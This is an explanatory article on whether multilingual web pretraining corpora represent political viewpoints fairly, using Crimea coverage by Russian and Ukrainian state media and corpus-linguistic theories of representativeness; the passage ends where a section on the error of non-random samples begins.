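# How well non-English pretraining corpora represent viewpoints on contested political topics

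## Pretraining data, languages and contested politics

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn each language from a sample of its written text, most of it from the public web. That sample may include political positions in roughly the proportions in which people hold them, or it may favour publishers that produce the most text, charge nothing for it and allow web crawlers. Research on political bias in language models has mostly dealt with left and right in the United States and Europe. Research on other languages, and on what governments publish in them, is recent and patchy.

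### Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English

Crimea is a peninsula on the northern side of the Black Sea. Most of its 2.4 million people are Russian-speaking ethnic Russians, according to *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), an early test of language models on disputed territories. In that test, GPT-4 identified Crimea as part of Russia when asked in Russian and as part of Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. Russia annexed the peninsula in March 2014 and has controlled it since. Each side can cite a referendum. In December 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved, 54% of Crimean voters backed Ukrainian independence, and the March 2014 referendum ended with a declared 96.7% for joining Russia, according to *The perils of Kremlin's influence* (2022). The United Nations resolution quoted in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) describes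 the 2014 vote as "having no validity".

Text about contested political topics differs by language, and Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured part of the difference in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted news articles by Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled media (outlets whose editorial line the government controls) from two web corpora that developers use for training. A language model split each article into single statements and rewrote them to make sense on their own. The researchers grouped the statements by topic and counted how many came from each side.

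The numbers of Russian and Ukrainian articles were comparable, at about 31,000 and 18,000, but their emphasis differed. Russian outlets supplied 96% of the statements about the bridge Russia built to Crimea and 65% of those about the 2014 referendum. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of the statements about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned. They also led in statements about the canal that used to supply Crimea with water. The wording differed too, with Russian articles on the bridge focusing on construction milestones and economic benefits, and Ukrainian ones on damage to shipping and archaeological sites.

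The balance shifts toward Russia in English, where Russian state-controlled outlets had 215,984 articles in the comparison and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. As a result, between 95% and 99% of the statements on most Crimean topics were Russian. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Li and colleagues also had a program choose which of 19 yes-or-no questions best distinguish Russian articles on Crimea from Ukrainian ones. For 93.9% of the articles, it chose the question of whether the text describes Crimea as part of Russia.

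These figures compare what two governments publish about Crimea, not everything a model might learn about it in either language. State media make up well under 1% of English web text, and private newspapers, blogs and encyclopedias also write about Crimea. The Ukrainian-language figures are based on two official newspapers, although about three quarters of Ukraine's non-English state-media pages in the same corpora come from editorially independent outlets.

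### How a model learns from text

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text from which a language model first learns, by predicting the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training the model gives a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training procedure compares this with the token that really follows and adjusts the model's parameters so that this token becomes a little more probable. Over the whole corpus, training pushes down the average of

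−log p(next token | preceding tokens).

Suppose a corpus held 100 sentences that opened with "In March 2014 Crimea", and 80 of them continued with "rejoined" and 20 with "fell". If the model gives probability p to "rejoined" and the rest to "fell", training minimises −(80 log p + 20 log(1 − p)). The minimum is at p = 0.8, the share of "rejoined" in the text. Real models do not reproduce proportions this exactly, because few passages share an opening and models generalise from one passage to another. Frequency still matters, however, and the formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The language of a question also matters, because the question is part of the text the model continues, and the training passages most like a Ukrainian question are in Ukrainian.

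Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and judgements about which of several answers is better. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a Swiss model of the same name. Pretraining used 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and roughly 40% of the data was not in English. Post-training covered only 149 languages and included a separate procedure for controversial topics. A model's answer about Crimea can therefore reflect its post-training as well as its pretraining corpus.

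### The open web corpora and their descent

Nearly all the public corpora derive from Common Crawl. This American nonprofit, founded in 2007, copies part of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler favours pages close to the well-linked core of the web and obeys robots.txt, the file that lists what a site's owner wants crawlers to skip. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which Common Crawl cites, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026), Common Crawl's director, writes that the dataset should be "representative of the open web", which is a different aim from representing what speakers of a language think.

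Raw web crawls contain menus, advertisements and gibberish, and they are not sorted by language. Each corpus in the table below is one team's attempt to sort and clean them.

| Corpus | First released | Source | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 2019 | Single Common Crawl snapshots, the earliest from November 2018 | More than 160 |
| mC4 | 2020 | 71 monthly Common Crawl snapshots | 101 |
| CulturaX | 2023 | mC4 and four releases of OSCAR | 167 |
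| FineWeb | 2024 | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | English only |
| FineWeb-2 | 2024 | What FineWeb's English filter left out | 1,868 pairs of language and script |

Two early multilingual corpora, mC4 and OSCAR, were built separately. At Google, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, built mC4 as the multilingual version of the English corpus C4. C4 had needed only one month's web crawl, but many other languages are so scarce on the web that the team used every snapshot then available. They kept each language with at least 10,000 pages. Researchers in Paris built OSCAR. Its early releases sorted text by language line by line, which split up pages that mixed languages. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, changed it to sort whole documents. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, then merged mC4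 with OSCAR, for a total of 13.5 billion documents, and removed noise and near-duplicates. That left 6.3 trillion tokens, more than half of them in languages other than English.

FineWeb and FineWeb-2 come directly from Common Crawl rather than from any of these. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) kept the pages that a language classifier scored as English. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) started from the remaining 60% or so of the text and adapted the cleaning rules to each language's statistics. Only 203 of its 1,868 language-script pairs have 10,000 documents or more, so the range of political opinion in the corpus can practically be studied in perhaps two hundred languages. The team chose the cleaning steps by training small models on the cleaned text and comparing their scores on tests such as reading comprehension and general knowledge.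 They note that these tests do not measure bias or diversity.

This shared source limits what audits can prove. If studies of CulturaX and FineWeb-2 both find that a certain newspaper is missing, they don't independently confirm each other, because a page that Common Crawl never fetched is absent from both. An audit of FineWeb-2 will also find nothing about events after April 2024, when its crawls end.

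### Why audits use stand-ins

Commercial developers do not publish the mixture of text they train on. Penedo and colleagues call the recipes "closely guarded trade secrets" and note that some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Even developers that release their models for download seldom release the training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of the main developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, and companies were least open about training data and computing power.

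The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum it must contain. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, providers must name their main datasets, describe their crawlers and summarise the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by volume of content. Such a list could show that a state news agency's site is a large source, but not how much of the agency's text survived filtering or what views it expresses. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the research group AIAL has found and scored 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports vague and incomplete information in them.

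Researchers therefore study open corpora in place of the secret ones. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), searched CulturaX for text that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They then tested whether commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from that text, which gives some evidence that the companies' own data contain it. Without such a test, the results of a CulturaX audit apply only to CulturaX. Apertus is one of the few large models for which outsiders can inspect both the training data and the outputs.

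### A language, a country and a viewpoint

A Russian-language corpus can include text from outside Russia, and even the text from Russia doesn't necessarily express the Kremlin's view. The page counts that Li and colleagues publish by language and by country show how loosely language and country correspond.

Nearly all the Icelandic state media text in FineWeb-2 comes from Iceland. State media from all countries account for 1.8% of the dataset's 3.01 million Icelandic pages, or about 54,000 pages. Iceland's own state outlets have 54,500 non-English pages there, which matches that total to within rounding.

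State media in Spanish come from several governments. Spain's state outlets have 1.18 million non-English pages in the dataset, Nicaragua's have 239,000 and Cuba's have 217,000. Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, but its state outlets have 13,300. The dataset also includes a US station aimed at Cuba. State media in Arabic likewise come from the Emirates, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and many other states, and France runs an Arabic radio service. A model trained on Arabic text therefore learns from governments that disagree with each other, and each government's share of that text depends on its budget and websites.

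Belarusian state outlets have 852,000 non-English pages in the dataset, but state-media pages in Belarusian, from all countries, total only about 164,000. At least four fifths of the outlets' non-English pages must therefore be in other languages, presumably mostly Russian. Anyone who looked for the government's influence only in Belarusian text would miss most of it.

The language people write in does not determine their political views. *Longitudinal change in language behaviour during protests* (2021) examined online comments by activists of the Euromaidan, the Ukrainian protest movement of 2013 and 2014 that drove out a president who had turned towards Moscow. Russian accounted for 59% of the comments and Ukrainian for 31%. A corpus builder who treated Russian-language text as a sample of pro-Russian opinion would have misclassified most of these comments.

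Comparisons between countries have to work around these problems. Waight and colleagues limited their worldwide test to 37 countries in which one language is dominant. This makes the link between a government and a language more credible, but it leaves out many multilingual states.

### Disputes of value and disputes of fact

A politically contested topic is a public question on which large groups of people, or governments, hold incompatible positions. The definition has to be based on the positions people hold rather than what they publish, because where the authorities punish one of the positions, text published inside the country may show no dispute.

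Some disputes are about values, such as whether the wishes of a region's residents should outweigh the integrity of existing borders, and full knowledge of the events of 2014 would not settle that question. In disputes about facts, one side can be wrong. Ukrainian identity predates the Soviet state, for example, although Russian state media have long presented Ukrainian nationhood as an early Soviet administrative creation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), which surveys these narratives, points out that the Russian Empire treated the Ukrainian language as a political threat and restricted publishing in it in 1863 and again in 1876.

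Most real controversies mix the two. In November 2018 Russian vessels seized three Ukrainian ships in the Kerch Strait, next to Crimea. In the statements that Li and colleagues extracted, both sides report the seizure, and their counts of the captured sailors are compatible ("over 20" and 24). They disagree on whether the ships had crossed a Russian border illegally, which depends on whose waters they were in. The question "Whose is Crimea?" can also mean two things. Russian media stress who controls the territory (Russia), and Ukrainian media stress whose title other states recognise (Ukraine's). Both answers are well established, but a model can sound partisan by giving one of them when the prompt doesn't specify which question is meant.

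The distinction between questions of value and questions of fact changes what one should want from a corpus. On a question of value, it is at least reasonable to ask that the text contain each position in proportion to the people who hold it, though which people to count and how to check are problems with their own literature. On a question of fact, a corpus that met this demand would reproduce the population's mistakes. Li and colleagues keep the two aims separate when they test models on disputed territories. One score measures whether the English answer agrees with a reference source, and another measures whether answers in different languages agree with each other. A model can do well on the second score by giving the same wrong answer in every language. The choice of Wikipedia as the reference source could also be contested.

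### From publisher to answer

A viewpoint passes through several stages before it reaches a model's answer, and each can make it more or less represented. Someone has to publish it in a given language on a public page. A crawler has to fetch the page, and the corpus builders' filters have to keep it. The model has to learn the viewpoint during pretraining, from this text and from what transfers from other languages. Finally, the assistant has to express it in an answer, and post-training affects what the assistant offers unprompted and what it declines to say.

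Evidence about one stage of a model's development does not by itself establish what happens at another. A million state-media pages in a crawl may have little effect among hundreds of millions of others, and a slanted answer may owe more to post-training than to the corpus. Waight and colleagues therefore studied the stages separately. They looked for Chinese state-coordinated text in a corpus, trained an open model further on such text to see how its answers changed, and then compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English.

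Many assistants also search the web while they respond, so their answers can reflect viewpoints that didn't come from training. In an early experiment on Crimea in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia when it answered without documents and Ukraine when it was given them. An audit run with web search on may therefore measure the search results rather than what the model learned in training.

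## What corpus linguists mean by a representative corpus

Corpus linguists study language through large collections of text and recorded speech, called corpora. They build these mainly for dictionaries, grammars and language teaching, and have long debated when a corpus can represent a whole language. Leech argued in *New resources, or just better old ones?* (2007) that a finding from an unrepresentative corpus holds only for that corpus. The debate is mostly about vocabulary and grammar, not opinions, but its concepts apply to pretraining corpora because these are also samples of text.

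### Population, frame, strata and size

Corpus linguists usually start from *Representativeness in corpus design* (Biber, 1993), which defines a sample as representative to the extent that it includes the full range of variability in a population. Corpus builders usually began by deciding how many texts they needed and how many words to take from each, but Biber left that decision until last.

A corpus builder first defines the target population, the whole body of texts that the corpus should represent, by setting its boundaries and naming the categories within it. For the Brown corpus, a million-word collection from the 1960s, the population was all English text printed in the United States in 1961, divided into fifteen categories such as press reportage, academic prose and mystery fiction. Without this definition, nobody can tell whether the corpus is representative, because there is nothing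 to compare it with.

Corpus linguists next need a sampling frame, a list of the population's members from which to draw the sample. The Brown corpus used the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. LOB, its British counterpart, used a national bibliography for books and a press directory for newspapers and magazines. Biber thought the library holdings less representative of everything in print than LOB's sources, but they had clear boundaries and a complete list. No such list exists for everyday conversation, and speakers produce more of it all the time.

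Corpus builders then divide the population into groups called strata, such as genres, and pick texts at random within each. This ensures that every genre with its own stratum is included, whereas a simple random sample, in which every text has the same chance of selection, can miss a rare genre. For example, if a genre made up one in 500 of all printed texts, a simple random sample of 500 texts, the number of samples in the Brown Corpus, would miss it with probability (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 37%.

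Stratifying by genre also makes averages more precise. Let W be the variance of some feature within genres and B the variance between them. The mean of a simple random sample of n texts has a variance of about (W + B)/n. If each genre's share of the sample matches its share of the population, the mean of a stratified sample has a variance of only W/n. Biber argued that B is typically larger than W, in which case stratifying cuts the variance by more than half.

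Size comes in only after that. In an earlier study, Biber compared 1,000-word extracts from the same texts. Common features such as pronouns and contractions were fairly stable across extracts, while rarer ones such as conditional clauses varied more and needed longer samples. He proposed giving every genre a minimum number of texts and dividing the rest according to how much each genre varies internally.

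Biber wanted a corpus to cover both situational and linguistic variability. Situational variability is variation in whether a text is spoken or written, whether it is published or private, who addresses whom, how factual it is, and what its purpose and topic are. Linguistic variability is variation in how features such as pronouns are distributed within texts, across texts and across types of text. The linguistic range depends on the situational range, because a corpus without private letters cannot show how people write them. A corpus also needs enough texts of each type, since one letter reveals little about how letters vary. Biber therefore recommended building a pilot corpus, analyzing it, revising the design, and repeating the cycle.

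### Writers, readers and texts

Atkins, Clear and Ostler (1992), in *Corpus design criteria*, doubted that standard sampling theory could apply to a language. The limits of the population are very difficult, and often impossible, to define rigorously. Even with clear limits, the population would be so large that a critic could always find some feature the sample lacks. There is also no obvious unit to sample, since words, sentences and whole texts are all candidates. They advised researchers to treat the sample as if it were sound, try to foresee objections, and ask whether the way it was obtained could explain the result.

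Atkins and her co-authors also distinguished two populations that "the language" might mean. One is what people say and write, where there are many producers and each has few receivers. The other is what people hear and read, where a few producers reach very large audiences. A corpus based on reception would give great weight to tabloid newspapers, although most linguists would deny that tabloids show how any individual speaks or writes. Atkins and her co-authors thought only production defines a language variety, but they told compilers to consider both because nobody can collect a representative sample of all production.

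Biber preferred to define the population as texts, regardless of how many people write or read each kind. Most people so rarely write or read some kinds, such as insurance documents, that a corpus sampled in proportion to either activity would hardly include them.

Web crawls fit none of these definitions well. A crawler may fetch a page once however many people have read it, so the crawl does not reflect reception. It also leaves out nearly all conversation and private correspondence, which make up most of the language people produce. As a collection of texts, a crawl is closer to Biber's idea, but nobody chose its range of text types.

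### Should the proportions match?

Stratified sampling does not determine how large each stratum should be. One option is to make the strata proportional, so that a genre accounting for 5% of the population gets 5% of the corpus. Biber rejected this option. He reasoned that a proportional corpus would have to follow what people actually produce, because nobody knows the shares of all genres in a language. By his rough estimate, the result would be 90% conversation and 3% letters and notes, with newspapers, fiction, academic prose, broadcasts and everything else in the remaining 7%. Such a corpus would mostly show that conversations resemble one another. It would also give little space to books and newspapers, although their influence is much greater than their numbers suggest.

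The British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection from the early 1990s, reflects a similar choice. Its compilers found that imaginative writing made up far less than a quarter of all written text, but they set its target at 25% of the corpus's written part because of literature's cultural influence.

In *Corpus Linguistics*, a conference paper whose argument he published again in 2001, the Hungarian linguist Tamás Váradi objected that Biber's definition let corpus builders claim representativeness without showing it. Statisticians and the public understand a representative sample as one with the same proportions as the population, and Váradi thought Biber had changed the word's meaning so that corpora could keep the label. He also objected that Biber offered no way to measure cultural importance, which left compilers to choose the evidence by taste. Váradi added that even the list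 of strata affects the result. If a corpus has one stratum for all reviews, it will include reviews of travel books only by chance, but a separate stratum for them guarantees their inclusion.

Váradi acknowledged that his own standard is hard to meet. Humour makes up nine of Brown's 500 samples, or 1.8%. Justifying that figure would require knowing what share of everything written in America that year was humorous, but estimating that share would require a sample that already had the right proportion of humour. He proposed avoiding this circularity by sampling people, because censuses record their age, sex and education. The British National Corpus did this for part of its spoken material. It chose 124 adults by age, sex and social class, who recorded their own conversations for up to a week and supplied about four million words.

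Both sides have a point, because they want to use a corpus for different purposes. Suppose that English speakers use 40 contractions per thousand words in conversation and 4 in print, and that conversation makes up 90% of the language. The overall average is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 4 = 36.4. A corpus with equal amounts of each gives the right figures for conversation and for print, but its overall average is 22. An analyst can correct this by weighting the two figures by their shares of the language. Biber's design is therefore good for comparing genres, but it gives a correct overall average only if the analyst knows those shares, and Váradi says nobody does.

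Pretraining minimises the average loss over the whole corpus, so an overrepresented genre has too much effect on the model unless the developers reweight the sources.

Leech tried to reconcile the two positions. He accepted proportionality but wanted to count acts of communication rather than texts, with each reception of a text by one person counting as an "atomic communicative event". A remark to one listener counts once and a radio programme with a million listeners counts a million times, so the programme should have a much greater chance of entering the corpus. This gives newspapers and broadcasts the weight that Biber wanted without anyone having to judge their cultural value.

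Leech conceded that audience figures do not exist for most texts, but he thought estimates would do. He regarded representativeness as a matter of degree, a goal that builders can approach but never prove they have reached. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the ideal is unattainable, but it does not fully answer Váradi's complaint, since anyone who claims to be closer to the goal still needs evidence of where it lies. Compilers have mostly avoided the problem. The builders of SYN2015, a corpus of written Czech, gave fiction, non-fiction and the press a third each and said the true proportions were unknown. The German reference corpus DeReKo makes no claim to be representative, and its users can assemble their own samples from it.

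### Choosing texts without looking at the language

John Sinclair, a British linguist who worked on the corpus behind the Cobuild dictionaries, saw how to select individual texts as the main question. In *Corpus and Text* (2004), he wanted compilers to use only external criteria, such as who wrote a text, for whom and in what setting. Internal criteria, such as vocabulary or style, lead to circular findings. A linguist who selects texts because they contain many proper nouns can't then report the frequency of proper nouns as a discovery.

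Sinclair applied the rule to *The Sun*, the tabloid said to be the document an ordinary English citizen was most likely to look at. A compiler who leaves it out because its style is a poor model has begun to shape the corpus to suit their own tastes. He also described a mistake in the precursor to the Bank of English, his group's large corpus. A sponsor had asked for plenty of good writing, so the precursor contained a lot of literary fiction. When the team wrote a grammar for learners, verbs such as "bark" and "grin" appeared too often as ways of introducing speech. The team could roughly correct for this because they had documented how they chose the texts.

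Atkins and colleagues noted that a corpus selected only on external criteria is liable to miss important differences between texts, because these criteria describe a text's context rather than its wording. They expected compilers to start with external evidence and then examine the language of the texts they had collected.

Builders of web corpora, by contrast, usually know little about who wrote a page or for whom, so they mostly filter pages by features of the text, as FineWeb-2's cleaning rules do. This is sensible for removing gibberish, but any effect on the mix of authors is accidental.

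Sinclair also held that analysts should contrast two parts of a corpus only if its builders designed each part to stand on its own, a principle that applies directly to multilingual corpora. A part that is adequate within a large corpus may be a poor sample of its own language variety. He also warned against matching corpora in different languages by topic, because people in different cultures divide up topics differently. If "politics" covers different things in two languages, a comparison of political text in the two will partly measure that difference.

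### Representative for which question?

Corpus linguists mean so many things by "representative" that the word has become hard to use. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, found ten meanings. Some writers use the word as general praise for their data, or to say that they selected texts without a particular focus. For others, a representative corpus contains typical or ideal cases, covers the variety in a population, is a miniature of it, or permits good estimates about it. Others mean that the corpus is balanced, or good enough for a particular purpose. The remaining two are the views that size matters more than representativeness and that no corpus can be representative.

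The word "balanced" is no clearer than "representative". Some linguists call a corpus balanced if its text types have equal shares, while others call it balanced if the shares match those in the language. A corpus can hardly meet both definitions, and there is no reliable measure of either. The textbook unit *Representativeness, balance and sampling* calls any claim of balance largely "an act of faith".

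The *Introduction* to Egbert, Biber and Gray's book defines representativeness as the extent to which a corpus allows accurate and meaningful generalisations about the language patterns typical of a domain (an area of language use). Representativeness depends on whether the corpus adequately covers the kinds of text in the domain and whether it adequately captures the distribution of the feature under study. The second depends partly on having enough texts.

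In *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice*, Egbert, Biber and colleagues (2022) assess coverage using what they call the operational domain, the part of the full domain that the corpus builder can actually sample. An evaluator compares the operational domain with the full domain, and then the corpus with the operational domain. A corpus can pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, a perfectly random sample of the pages on Common Crawl's servers would match its operational domain but lack everything the crawler never fetched.

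How much text a corpus needs depends on the feature being studied. According to Sinclair, Brown has 69,002 different word forms, of which 35,065 occur only once. He estimated that even an outline description of a word needs at least 20 instances, so Brown's million words are plenty for studying "the", which occurs 69,970 times, but too few for the roughly half of the vocabulary that occurs only once. Phrases need even more text. Sinclair suggested a corpus of 20 million words for studying a phrase of two words that each occur 20 times per million, and 200 million for a phrase of three such words.

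Researchers therefore can't call a corpus representative without saying what it is for. A corpus that represents *The Times* doesn't represent newspapers in general, let alone English. This position is more useful than Biber's earlier one because it replaces a general label with claims that someone can check. However, researchers could also use it as an excuse to collect whatever is convenient and then pick a question to suit it. They can guard against this by stating the question and the domain before examining the corpus.

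Pretraining corpora are not built for a single research question, because their builders want models that can answer almost anything. A corpus may be adequate for learning grammar but not for learning what people think about a disputed border. Sinclair held that anyone who takes a selection from a corpus has to show that the selection is representative. That rule would apply to anyone who draws conclusions from the Ukrainian part of a web crawl, for example.

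### Is the web a corpus?

An earlier survey, *The state of the art in corpus linguistics*, distinguished archives, which accumulate text, from corpora, which are designed or required to be representative. By that standard, Sinclair did not consider the web a corpus, though he thought it a remarkable resource. Its size was unknown and constantly changing, nobody had designed it for linguistic purposes, and search engines sampled it in ways that left unclear what population the samples came from.

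Adam Kilgarriff and Gregory Grefenstette had already taken the other side in 2003, in their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Computational Linguistics*. They defined a corpus as a collection of texts that someone treats as an object of language or literary study, so the web qualifies. They agreed that the web represents only itself, but added that the same is true of other corpora in any well-understood sense. Neither side claims that the web mirrors a language, and they disagree partly about the word "corpus", which Sinclair defines by its design and Kilgarriff and Grefenstette define by its use.

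The web then became a cheaper and more convenient source. The British National Corpus had cost more than a million pounds. Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell (2007) wrote that this expense had been entirely justified in 1990, but that web-related developments had since met many of the same needs for many languages. They found that getting the right reference corpus from the web is often better than using whatever is available. Atkins had also co-written the 1992 design criteria.

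Early web corpora were built from search engine results. With the BootCaT toolkit, which Marco Baroni and Silvia Bernardini presented in 2004, a user supplies some words typical of a subject. The program combines them at random into queries, downloads the top results, extracts new search words from those pages and repeats the process. When Baroni and Bernardini checked 30 pages from an English corpus and 30 from an Italian one, they found ten of the English pages and nine of the Italian pages unacceptable. The method also tends to return what the user already expected, a form of Sinclair's circularity.

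Large crawls don't rely on seed words, and part of Sinclair's objection doesn't apply to them, because a Common Crawl snapshot doesn't change once published and anyone can count its pages. But it remains unclear what population those pages sample. Size does not solve this, although builders of very large corpora have sometimes assumed that a corpus becomes balanced once it is big enough. Adding pages from the same sampling frame reduces random error but doesn't add the texts that the frame excludes.

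The problem becomes harder with several languages. Linguists often call two corpora comparable if they were built with the same sampling method. FineWeb-2 roughly meets that condition, since all its languages come from the same crawls and go through the same processing steps. But if speakers of one language discuss public affairs on open websites and speakers of another do so in closed messaging apps, the same crawler will collect more of the first group's discussion than the second's.

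### Where the text and the speakers are

Some researchers have compared web text with independent information about each country's population. In 2019 Jonathan Dunn and Ben Adams assigned web pages from Common Crawl and posts from Twitter to countries, then compared the amount of text from each country with its population. They assigned the web pages using national domain endings such as .fr or .ke. The correlation with population was 0.49 for the web and 0.60 for Twitter. Squaring these figures shows that population accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries in the amount of web text, and a little over a third for Twitter.

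This comparison follows Váradi's advice to use an independent source of knowledge about the speakers, and it shows that web text is a poor guide to where people live. It leaves out the many sites whose addresses end in .com, which doesn't identify a country. Dunn and Adams also proposed using the comparison to weight the text, so that text from underrepresented countries counts for more. Such weights help only if the few pages from a country resemble what its other inhabitants would write.

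In *Dataset Geography* (2022), Fahim Faisal, Yinkai Wang and Antonios Anastasopoulos looked instead at the content of texts. They used a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in datasets for training and testing language software and to link those names to countries, then compared the result with where each language's speakers live. This method doesn't need web addresses, and it can reveal, for instance, that a dataset in an African language is mostly about Europe and America.

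A web page can be assigned to a country by its address or by the places it mentions, and the two methods can disagree. A Moscow newspaper's article about Kyiv counts towards Russia by its .ru address but towards Ukraine by the places it mentions. Neither method identifies the author's own country with certainty, let alone the author's opinions. Even so, if a country has a third of a language's speakers but supplies a hundredth of the corpus's text in that language, the corpus can reflect that country's particular concerns only weakly.

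### Tests for any corpus

These writers disagree about definitions, but one can draw a common set of tests from their work:

1. State the population before looking at the corpus, including which texts or people are outside it. For political views the population may have to be people.
2. Compare the sampling frame with that population, and list what the frame leaves out.
3. Decide whether each text counts once, once per writer or once per reader.
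4. Check whether the builders selected texts by their origin and purpose or by their wording.
5. Find an independent source, such as a census or audience figures, for the shares that the strata should have. Without one, report each stratum separately and give no overall average.
6. Count the instances of the feature under study, since the total number of words says little about a rare one.
7. Before comparing two languages, ask whether each part of the corpus would be an adequate sample on its own.
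8. Read the documentation to see whether a surprising result could come from the way the builders chose the texts.

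## Whose views a corpus could represent, and how to compute the error

A pretraining corpus can represent one population's views well and another's badly, so anyone who calls it slanted has to say which population they are comparing it with. Suppose 58% of the pages about a border treaty in a language's corpus support the treaty. If 58% of everything published about the treaty supports it but only 40% of the language's speakers do, the corpus is accurate about publications but overstates speakers' support by 18 percentage points.

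In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) ask whether a model should reflect the opinions of global users, local communities, domain experts or historically marginalised groups. They argue that this choice is a policy decision that statistics cannot settle. A corpus builder has at least six options.

### Six possible target populations

The most democratic target is all speakers of the language, with each person counting once. Pollsters can estimate their views, using census data to weight the responses. But most people never write publicly about a border treaty, so a crawler can't collect their views on it. Speakers of one language also live under different governments, so a poll of all Spanish speakers about Mexico's energy policy would include millions of people in Spain and Argentina who have no stake in it.

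A crawl comes closer to representing the people who write online, since it can at least fetch their text. However, if a government jails some of its critics and the rest stop posting, a corpus without their views can still match the population of online writers, because that population no longer includes them.

Published text is easier to define, and Biber preferred to count texts rather than people. A corpus that matched the published text would let a model describe a public debate as it appears in print. But publishers can change this population by publishing more. A news agency that doubles its output on the treaty doubles its weight, even if nobody has changed their mind.

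Weighting texts by readership, as Leech proposed, would partly correct this, because an agency could not increase its share by publishing many texts on a website that nobody visits. But people don't necessarily agree with what they read, and where a government controls the most popular newspapers and channels, weighting by audience also increases the government's share.

Expert opinion makes sense as a target for questions of fact, such as how many people died in a famine. It suits questions of value less well, because historians and lawyers have no special authority on whether a treaty is worth the concessions it requires. Governments can also influence who becomes an expert, by appointing professors and closing archives.

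A corpus could represent the views of the model's users, who have the most direct stake in its answers. But corpus builders cannot know in advance who the users will be, and users may not want answers that reflect their own opinions. For example, someone who asks for the arguments against a treaty may well support it.

Recruitment can unintentionally narrow the population a sample represents. In 2025, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models behave. Participants could explain their judgements in their own languages, but they all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. The sample therefore left out people who cannot read English, who depend most on a model's other languages.

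For disputes about values, speakers' opinions seem the most defensible reference, provided the analyst states which country's speakers count. Published text is easier to measure, but an audit that only counts pages cannot compare a corpus with speakers' opinions, only with published text.

### A corpus as a mixture of sources

The viewpoint distribution of a corpus is the set of shares that different positions have in it on one disputed question. It depends on how much each type of source publishes and on what those sources write:

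share of view v = Σ over sources s of (share of s) × (share of v within s).

Suppose state media supply 30% of the pages about the treaty, diaspora outlets (publications by and for speakers abroad) supply 10%, and other sites supply 60%. Support for the treaty appears in 90% of the state pages, 10% of the diaspora pages and 50% of the rest. Support therefore appears in 58% of all pages about the treaty (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.58).

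An analyst can use this formula to trace a change in the total to its cause. If a filter removed all the diaspora pages, support would rise to 57/90, or 63%, even though the remaining pages had not changed. If the share of state media pages supporting the treaty fell to 70%, the total would fall to 52%.

The shares must be calculated from pages on the topic, not from all pages. Most web pages are about other things, such as shopping and sport, and state media are likely to write about politics more often than the average site. The invented corpus below has 100 million pages and produces the shares used above.

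| Source type | All pages | Share of all pages | Pages on the treaty | Share of pages on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State media | 1,000,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 30% |
| Diaspora outlets | 200,000 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 10% |
| Other sites | 98,800,000 | 98.8% | 60,000 | 60% |

An analyst who used state media's share of all pages in the language would calculate 50.3% support instead of 58% and conclude that state media hardly matter. Their share of all text in a language is therefore a poor estimate of their share of the text on one dispute.

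The search terms used to find pages on a topic can introduce a slant. Searching for the "reunification" of Crimea will mostly find text that approves of it, while searching for its "annexation" will mostly find text that does not. Searching for a place name or a date is safer. Many pages report a dispute without taking a side, and they need their own category because a corpus of mostly neutral reporting would otherwise look polarised.

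Each page must be assigned to only one source type, because counting it in two would double its weight. If a private news portal reprints a state agency's article, the analyst has to choose between the two categories. Longer pages also carry more weight, because training averages the loss over tokens rather than pages. If state media's articles are twice as long as everyone else's, state media supply 60 of every 130 tokens about the treaty, and support rises from 58% to 65%.

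A correct overall figure can hide large errors about individual groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to groups of people instead of sources. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model swaps the two rates. The overall rate is 50% for both the people and the model, but the model is wrong by 60 points about each group. A Spanish-language corpus could likewise match the average opinion of Spanish speakers while swapping the opinions of Mexicans and Spaniards.

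### The error of a non-random sample

The usual margin of error assumes a random sample, which a web corpus is not. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error of any sample, random or not.

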